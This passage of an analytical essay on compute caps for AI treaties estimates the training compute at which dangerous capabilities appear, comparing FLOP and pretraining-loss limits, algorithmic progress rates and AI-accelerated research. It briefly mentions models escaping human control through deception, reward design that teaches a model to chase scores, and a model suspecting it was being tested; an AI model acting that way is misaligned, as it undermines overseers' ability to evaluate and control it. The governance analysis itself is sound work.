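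The difficulty of enforcing a low cap is a good reason to doubt that it would work, but that difficulty doesn't change C*. If 10^25 FLOP is enough for superintelligence, a perfectly enforced cap of 10^27 would not prevent it. In that case a treaty would need other tools, such as the restrictions on research into better training methods in MIRI's draft.

Rules could also slow AI development without setting a FLOP limit. One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute, for example 70%, on running models for outside users, and another 25% on safety work that outsiders can inspect. That would leave 5% for everything else, including training more capable models. Such a rule could be written without estimating C*. But as companies' stock of chips grows, that 5% would amount to more compute, so the rule would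 delay training runs from reaching C* but not prevent it.

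## The view that training compute no longer tracks danger

The views above differ on how many FLOP are dangerous, but they all involve limiting FLOP. Other critics think training compute no longer predicts a model's abilities well enough to be the basis for a limit. If two models trained with the same compute can differ enormously in ability, even a careful probability distribution over FLOP describes the wrong variable.

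The computer scientist Sara Hooker made an early version of this argument in 2024. According to Heim and Koessler, she questioned whether training compute was a good proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds might quickly become obsolete. They agreed that she had raised some real problems, but thought she had paid too little attention to the purpose of thresholds, which is to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny. Their reply is less helpful in defending a compute cap, because a cap bans the training run instead of prompting scrutiny of the model.

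### What the count leaves out

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining used 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, and more pretraining compute reliably produced a better model. In a 2025 article, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind described several newer methods that had weakened this relationship.

One is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the probabilities a larger "teacher" model assigns to each possible next word. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Regulators typically count only the student's compute, which in this case understates the total by a factor of about 30.

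Developers also train models on text written by other models. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took about a quarter of the pretraining budget, by one account an extreme case. Leaving it out would change the total by only about a tenth of an order of magnitude. Leaving out the compute used to train GPT-4o, the stronger model that wrote the text, is a larger omission. The usual counts also exclude compute used for reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

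Even the FLOP that regulators count differ in how much ability they add. Training a model to reason at length adds far more ability per FLOP than further pretraining does, at least once the pretrained model is good. Tools and software built around a finished model add more ability without any further training.

If only pretraining methods were improving, regulators could lower their compute thresholds from time to time. Proponents of this view think the harder problem is that nobody knows how much ability each kind of compute adds, or how the kinds interact.

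That is a serious problem for predicting a model's abilities from its training FLOP, but a cap doesn't require predicting what each model can do. Danger-onset compute (C*) is the least compute that can produce a dangerous model, so it doesn't matter if most runs of that size produce harmless ones. A cap at 10^24 FLOP works as long as no run below 10^24 is dangerous, even if compute is nearly useless for ranking the models above it.

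If inspectors count each run separately, a developer can train a teacher, a data generator, a reward model and a student, each with just under the cap of 10^24 FLOP, and put almost 4 × 10^24 FLOP into the final product. A treaty could prevent this by counting every run that contributes to a model. Its drafters would still have to decide what to do about teachers trained before it took effect, which may have used hundreds of times as much compute as the cap allows.

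### What Anthropic disclosed

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that outsiders had been overestimating how much his company used. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

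According to IT之家, McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in AI ability to better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up further as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. He wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of single training runs. He said that relying on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP had already left an incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face outside regulation.

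Anthropic supported a threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point in SB 53, California's AI safety law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the change might newly cover more of Anthropic's models than of theirs. The recommendation is some evidence against the strongest version of the criticism, that training compute has stopped mattering, because a company that believed this would have little reason to ask for a lower compute threshold.

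In the disclosure, McCandlish gave no figure for any individual model and did not say which ones exceeded 10^26 FLOP. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov guessed that the exceptions were Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5. He also guessed at amounts of compute, using 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a working figure for Fable 5 and suggesting about 1.5 × 10^27 for a model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. Nesov had earlier put the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 and now thinks several of them took less than 10^26, so even a well-informed outsider can be wrong by a factor of three or more.

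Such errors affect forecasts based on trends. The time-horizon calculation assumed that Claude Opus 4.6 was trained with 10^26 FLOP, and its estimate of C* rises or falls in proportion to that figure. If the model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP instead, the estimated compute needed for software tasks that take a person a working month drops from 10^27.4 to 10^26.9 FLOP on the faster trend.

On the same day, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese AI publication 机器之心, he argued that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one run, even if it put no limits on its own research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic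 data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

If Kaplan is right, a cap of 10^27 FLOP, like the one Aguirre proposed, might never constrain such a developer. We can conclude much less about a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which is a hundred times lower than the 10^26 FLOP that Kaplan and McCandlish discuss.

### Pretraining loss as the rival measure

Kaplan was responding to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki suggested that developers track a model's pretraining loss (its average error in predicting text, also called log-perplexity) and use it to help set shared limits on development.

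Pachocki argues that loss summarises a model's general ability in one number, does not saturate as benchmarks do, and may provide early warning of new abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Loss is attractive as the basis for a cap because it already reflects better data and algorithms. A developer who finds a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute can get under a FLOP limit that way, but not under a loss limit.

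OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best unreleased model in November was at 0.732. At the recent rate, the company would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the old rate, it would have taken about a year and a half to reach 0.70. The sample of code is small, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was an artefact of the measurement.

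Changing the measure does not remove the need for a distribution. Let L* be the highest loss at which a competent developer could still turn a pretrained model into a dangerous one. Let L(c) be the lowest loss that c FLOP of pretraining can reach with the methods of a stated date. Leaving aside the compute used in post-training, a run is big enough when L(c) is no higher than L*, so

F(c) = P(L* ≥ L(c)).

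Measuring loss directly removes the uncertainty about L(c), but L* is as unknown as C*. Pachocki says he does not know which abilities will appear in his range, and Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

### Equal loss, unequal models

Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but would work poorly as a limit. He objects mainly that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, and he supported this with figures for both companies' models. The right-hand column gives scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a higher score means a more capable model.

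| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart in capability, more than twice the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is 12 points more capable. A FLOP limit might well have had the same flaw, since GPT-4.5's lower loss came at least partly from its larger size.

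OpenAI's chart suggests that the problem lasted for years. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although they are almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. A 2023 cap on loss at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of that progress. However, a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the comparison between the two models.

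Kaplan's newer figures give more support to loss as a predictor of capability. 机器之心 gives the loss and capability of seven Anthropic models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. Ranking the models by loss gives the same order as ranking them by capability, except that one adjacent pair is reversed. The later models mostly have lower losses, so better post-training could explain some of this match. Even so, loss may predict capability fairly well while post-training methods change slowly, but badly when something like reasoning training arrives.

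OpenAI's losses are not comparable with Anthropic's. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the average loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90 nats. If one developer's method splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 130, the averages are 0.90 and 0.69 nats per token, and the second model seems to have reached Pachocki's range. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would fix this. The companies also use different test data, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set (2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

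Gaming is harder to deal with. Customers do not choose a model for its pretraining loss, so a developer can make the loss look worse and lose almost nothing, for example by changing the last phase of pretraining or using a different training objective. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite measured perplexity. They expect auditors to catch tricks that crude, but they are less sure that anyone can define the line between a legitimate change of method and gaming.

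Kaplan's last objection is that a loss limit would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller pretrained models, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits of four models given the same round of post-training, scores for misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained bases got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested.

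### The case for counting FLOP anyway

Heim and Koessler say that capability tests and effective compute track risk better than training compute but are much harder to measure. Like MIRI, they favour FLOP because a developer can estimate the total before training and outsiders can check it. A developer can measure loss before the model is finished, but only after pretraining, and to check it an outsider needs access to the model and a test set that the developer has not trained on.

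Training compute is also harder to game than loss. A developer can easily make loss look worse, but using less compute with a given method generally produces a weaker model. A limit on total training compute covers reinforcement learning, so a developer gains nothing by relabelling pretraining as a later stage. The limit would still encourage developers to put compute into whichever stage adds the most ability per FLOP, which may be the kind of reinforcement learning that worries Kaplan.

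Checking a number is of little use, though, if dangerous runs become too small to find. In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities take. At the chip speed MIRI assumes, 1,000 hidden H100s would need more than three years to perform 10^26 FLOP, and 10,000 would need about four months. Satellites can usually find a building that holds 10,000. Inspectors therefore still have a fair chance of catching a 10^26 FLOP run, but the disclosure is worse news for caps that rely on catching much smaller runs.

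### Does the distribution survive?

The criticism would make the distribution useless if ability hardly depended on compute between roughly 10^22 and 10^27 FLOP, the range where a cap might be set. F(c) would then be flat there, and no cap in the range would be safer than any other. None of the evidence shows this. Critics have shown that models with similar loss can differ greatly and that 10^26 FLOP is enough for a frontier model of 2026, but not that 10^22 FLOP is enough. The researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind still expected frontier abilities to appear first in the models with the most compute.

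The criticism makes an undated distribution for C* nearly worthless. One made in 2023, before reasoning training, puts too little probability on low values today. The criticism also means the analyst must say whether C* includes the compute used for teacher models, data generators and reward models.

The distribution should also be wider, which matters more to analysts who started with a narrower one. Suppose, for illustration, that these problems add an independent uncertainty with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. An analyst who started with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude would lower the 5% quantile by a factor of 2.4. The trend-based curve had a standard deviation of 1.1, so its 5% quantile would fall by a factor of 4.3.

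## How fast the required compute falls

Any estimate of danger-onset compute (C*) goes out of date as methods improve. The usual assumption is that training becomes three times as efficient each year, which lowers C* by about half an order of magnitude a year. Recent estimates range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year. Over five years, a twofold rate would lower C* by 1.5 orders of magnitude and a sixtyfold rate by almost nine, so the assumed rate can matter more than the starting estimate.

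Estimates disagree partly because they count different kinds of improvement. Some cover only better pretraining methods and data, while others also include additional post-training and letting the finished model use more inference compute.

### Pretraining methods and data

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's error in predicting Wikipedia articles and a standard collection of older text. They then fitted a scaling law like Chinchilla's, adding the assumption that each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying a model's parameters and training data by fixed factors. Leaving out post-training, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. The 95%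 interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a fall of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year.

That rate implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* investigates where it came from. The researchers removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements they tested reduced the required compute by less than a factor of two each, and the total reduction was less than a factor of ten.

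Two larger changes explained most of the rest, and both become more valuable as training runs grow. One was replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The advantage extrapolates to 352-fold for a run of about 10^22 FLOP. The other was Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and data. In total, the researchers could account for a 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year.

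So some of what looks like steady invention may be the growing benefit of a few old inventions as training runs got bigger. Developers capped at 10^24 FLOP would still benefit from new methods, but they could no longer get more out of the transformer each year by training larger models. This is a reason to expect C* to fall more slowly under a cap, but the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so they are weak evidence about runs of 10^24 FLOP.

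The rate also depends on the model used for comparison. The researchers imagined a series of ever larger transformers that use only part of the network for each token. The series seems to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

### Why newer estimates are higher

Predicting Wikipedia text well is only part of what makes a recent model useful. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score S depends on its training compute F:

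S = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures how much the score rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation share methods but differ in compute. The average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

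The rate of decline is the weak point of this estimate. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold rate and Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold rate, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. For each level of ability, it tracks the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median fall in required compute across levels was sixteenfold a year, and an average weighted by judgement was about sixtyfold. MIRI forecast a twentyfold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

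| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Years for C* to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 0.32 | 6.2 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 0.45 | 4.4 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores, most capable models | 6× | 0.78 | 2.6 |
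| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores, best methods | 9× | 0.95 | 2.1 |
| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 1.20 | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60× | 1.76 | 1.1 |

MIRI's figures describe catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers can reproduce an ability that some model already has. Reproducing an ability is easier than reaching a new one, because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs. C* for an ability that no model has yet shown should therefore fall at a rate closer to the slower ones. Once one model has the ability, the catch-up rate becomes more relevant.

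Both rates matter for a cap. MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing models, so developers trying to match the best of them with less than 10^24 FLOP would be catching up, while developers trying to build the first superintelligence under the cap would have no existing superintelligence to catch up to.

Sixtyfold is probably too high even for catching up. C* concerns the least compute that will do, so it makes sense to follow the most efficient models. But outsiders' estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of three or more, and a model is more likely to look like an efficiency record if they have underestimated its compute. Developers can also train for the benchmarks, which raises scores more than real ability.

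### Post-training

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit for measuring improvements made after pretraining. This unit, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise a model's score as much as the improvement does. An analyst measures it by testing a model with and without the improvement, then using similar models of different sizes to estimate how much extra training compute would raise the score by the same amount. If ten times the compute normally adds ten points and a new prompting method adds seven, the gain is 10^0.7, or about fivefold.

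Most of the improvements in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, but the survey predates reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that the switch to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

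We can check this against models that had almost the same pretraining loss, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* scores them at 1.77, 2.28 and 2.51. With a slope of 0.168, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 is equivalent to multiplying training compute by e^(0.51/0.168), or about 21. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 is equivalent to multiplying it by about 82, and the gain from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet by about 11.

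These figures are rough. The o3 gain ranges from 40-fold to nearly 500-fold depending on which Llama slope is used, and the reasoning models also used far more inference compute during the tests. C* includes the compute used for reinforcement learning, so the net saving is smaller than the gain. Tenfold still looks like a cautious estimate for the best reasoning models of 2025.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence that progress accelerated on three of four measures of ability, driven by reasoning models. Whether that acceleration lasts matters a good deal for a cap. If reasoning was a single discovery, it lowered C* once, but if reinforcement learning keeps improving at the same pace, the yearly rate at which C* falls has gone up.

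### How far inference can replace training

A cap on training compute does not limit how much compute a finished model can use when it runs. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured the trade-off between training compute and compute used during play for programs that play the board game Hex. A program with a tenth of the training compute could play equally well if it had about fifteen times as much compute for searching through moves.

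Language models show a similar trade-off between training and inference compute, but only within limits. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues tested it on mathematics problems. On problems that a small model could solve some of the time, extra inference let it outperform a model 14 times larger. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped very little, and more pretraining was a better use of compute.

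Repeated attempts show why the exchange stops. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a single attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. If the chance is one in a million, reaching 95% takes three million attempts, and if the model lacks some necessary piece of knowledge, no number of attempts will be enough. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. That is easy when a program either breaks into a computer or doesn't, but much harder when checking an answer takes weeks in a laboratory. Long reasoning is more efficient than blind repetition because the model can build on partial results, but it also depends on what the model learned in training. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models reached higher scores at large inference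 budgets, which is consistent with this.

Within those limits, anyone who wants a single dangerous result needs little inference compute. A dense model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a billion tokens of reasoning takes 2 × 10^20 FLOP, a five-thousandth of a training run at 10^24 FLOP. Replacing a research staff takes far more. Ten thousand copies each generating 50 tokens a second for a year would need about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the training run.

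### AI that speeds up the research

All the rates in the table describe periods when people did most of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines what has changed since. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main result, that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

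*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

The measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

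*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates an earlier acceleration of 1.95 times around April 2024, when METR's comparison period was just beginning. If both estimates are right, the recent doubling is measured against a baseline that had itself nearly doubled. The earlier estimate is less secure, since the same method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none.

A doubling in overall progress requires methods to improve at more than twice their old rate, because training compute contributes to progress too and has not sped up. Let g_c and g_m be the yearly growth in compute and in the efficiency of methods, both in orders of magnitude, and let s be the overall speedup. The new growth in efficiency is then

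s × (g_c + g_m) − g_c.

With compute growing fourfold a year and the efficiency of methods threefold, g_c is 0.60 and g_m is 0.48 orders of magnitude a year. A speedup of 1.4 raises efficiency growth from threefold to eightfold a year (0.91 orders of magnitude), and a speedup of 1.9 raises it to 28-fold (1.45 orders of magnitude). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that a speedup of 2 would make efficiency grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast in orders of magnitude, or 16-fold to 27-fold a year.

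Applying the 28-fold figure to C* for the whole field would be a mistake. The calculation assumes that benchmark scores rise steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, and small changes in s change the result enormously. It also describes only one company, whose methods are secret. McCandlish's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP fits with unusually fast progress in methods, though.

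Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule out the possibility that there was only a single jump. The public models alone could support that reading, with one step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the trend. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the analysis of possible bottlenecks is redacted.

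### Falling prices

Training can become cheaper without C* falling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates the roughly threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from a yearly gain of about 1.3-fold in FLOP per dollar. Together they make a given ability about 3.9 times cheaper to train each year, but only the algorithmic gain reduces the FLOP required.

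Better chips alone would cut the price of a 10^24 FLOP run from a million dollars to about $270,000 in five years. More people could then afford to break the treaty, but a run of that size would be no more dangerous. The price of using a finished model is an even worse guide to C*, because it also depends on the model's size, competition and the seller's profit margin.

### Moving the distribution

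Each of these improvements subtracts from log10 C*. If log10 C* has a median of 27 and a standard deviation of 1.5 when negotiators sign a treaty, the chance that 10^24 FLOP is enough is about 2%.

Now suppose that better methods lower C* by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the true rate stays the same for five years. The total reduction is 2.5 ± 1.0. Better post-training and heavier use of inference lower C* by another 1 ± 0.5. The median becomes

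27 − 2.5 − 1 = 23.5,

and if the errors are independent, the standard deviation becomes

√(1.5² + 1.0² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.9.

The median is now below 10^24 FLOP, and the chance that a run of that size is enough has risen from 2% to about 60%.

| Assumption over five years | Median of log10 C* | Chance that 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing improves | 27 | 2% |
| Only methods improve, by 0.5 a year | 24.5 | 39% |
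| Post-training and inference also subtract 1 | 23.5 | 60% |
| Everything together improves sixfold a year | 23.1 | 69% |

The sixfold rate comes from benchmark scores that already reflect post-training and inference, so the last row subtracts nothing more for them. Counting them twice would raise the chance to about 85%.

Negotiators who accept a 5% risk would have to lower the cap faster than the median falls, because the distribution widens as it shifts down. Their cap would be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at signing and about 3 × 10^20 FLOP five years later, a reduction of 4.1 orders of magnitude.

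An uncertainty of 0.2 in the yearly rate is also small when published estimates range from 0.3 to 1.8. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.4 lowers the chance that 10^24 FLOP is enough only slightly, to 58%, but it cuts the 5% quantile to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 chip could perform in an afternoon.

### What limits on research would change

These figures assume that research continues freely. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict it and bar monitored training runs from using methods invented after the treaty took effect. If such rules cut the gain from methods to 0.1 ± 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, the chance that 10^24 FLOP is enough after five years would be about 18% instead of 60%. Even with no new training methods, the chance would reach 10% as developers made fuller use of post-training and inference. Restricting research can therefore protect a cap as much as setting it much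 lower at the start.

A cap on training also slows research indirectly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points out that some of the best ideas look unimpressive in small experiments, so researchers who can't do large training runs may never discover how good they are.

Experiments of every size need compute as well. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of how the speed of AI research depends on its inputs:

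research speed ≈ (speed of researchers)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

Kwa uses the formula to explain why AI can make researchers 2.8 times as productive but speed up research only 1.8 times. The formula also gives a rough idea of how a treaty limiting compute might affect the speed of research. Cotra thinks AI may now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. If they kept that speedup but had a tenth of the compute, research would still run about 1.3 times as fast as it did without AI. With a hundredth of the compute, it would run at about 45% of its speed without AI. The formula may not hold for cuts that large, but it suggests that moderate limits on compute would not offset the help researchers get from AI models already in use.

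Limits on research can't undo progress made before the treaty takes effect, and MIRI allows one to two years for that. If efficiency rose twentyfold a year, as in MIRI's later forecast, methods would become up to 400 times as efficient in that time, compared with up to nine times at the usual rate. After a 400-fold gain, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much as a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP using 2025 methods. That is close to the largest known training run, so nearly all of the margin MIRI left below the frontier would be gone before the cap applied.

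## Which dangerous capability comes first

Better methods lower danger-onset compute (C*) for every capability, but from different starting levels. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the revoked US order covered models that might help non-experts make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. MIRI would add automated AI research to this list, partly because a treaty's limits on research would be harder to verify if many people had AI that could do the research for them.

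A cap meant to prevent every danger on such a list has to stay below the one that needs the least compute. C* for the whole list is therefore the minimum of the separate onsets:

C*_min = min(C*_1, …, C*_n).

### Combining the curves

Let F_i(c) be the chance that a run of size c is enough for capability i. The run is safe only if it is too small for all of them. If the onsets are independent, the chance of that is the product of the separate chances of safety, so

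F_min(c) = 1 − Π(1 − F_i(c)).

Whether or not the onsets are independent, F_min(c) is at least the largest F_i(c) and at most the sum of all the F_i(c). The sum is usually too high because it double-counts any run that is enough for two capabilities.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the median onset is 10^26 FLOP for help with weapons, 10^26.5 FLOP for automated AI research and 10^27.5 FLOP for escape from human control, each with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude.

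| Run size | Weapons | AI research | Escape | At least one, if they move together | At least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.02% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| 10^25 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 0.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| 10^26 | 50% | 30.9% | 6.7% | 50% | 68% |

If the onsets move together, then when one is lower than expected, the others are lower by the same amount. Help with weapons then always comes first, and the other two capabilities add nothing to the risk.

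For a short list of capabilities, it makes little difference whether the onsets move together or are independent. A negotiator who accepts a 5% risk would set the cap at 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP if they move together and at 1.7 × 10^24 if they are independent. The difference matters more for a long list, because each extra capability might be one that needs unexpectedly little compute. With ten capabilities that all have a median of 10^26 FLOP, the chance that 10^25 FLOP is enough for at least one is 82% if the onsets are independent and 15.9% if they move together. If a shared factor accounts for four-fifths of the variance in each onset, the chance is about 37%.

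General ability is the obvious shared factor. A model that reasons better is likely to be better at biology, hacking and research, so a discovery that reduces the compute needed for general ability lowers all the onsets at once. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides some direct evidence for this in AI research. It compared how efficiently models choose experiments with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two straight lines, one before December 2025 and one after, explained 95% of the variation. But efficiency doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before that date and with every 4.6 points after it. General ability therefore predicts this skill well only until the relationship changes, which is a reason to assume that the onsets are strongly but not perfectly correlated.

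### Biological weapons

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the usual safety filters switched off.

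Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

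Beginners gain much more from AI in work done on a computer than in laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. An analyst who relied on tests like these would estimate that AI becomes dangerous at a lower level of training compute than would an analyst who waited for success in a laboratory.

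Anthropic's judgements concern newer models and more skilled users. A model meets the company's lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher threshold if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 met the lower threshold but not the higher one. It had also been unsure about Mythos 5. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 says that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

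Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 as meeting the lower threshold in July. Opus 5 is not among the 2026 Claude models that Vladimir Nesov guessed took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. If Nesov and Anthropic are both right, C* for this kind of help was already below 10^26 FLOP by July. The trial doesn't contradict this, because its models were a year older and its participants had less training.

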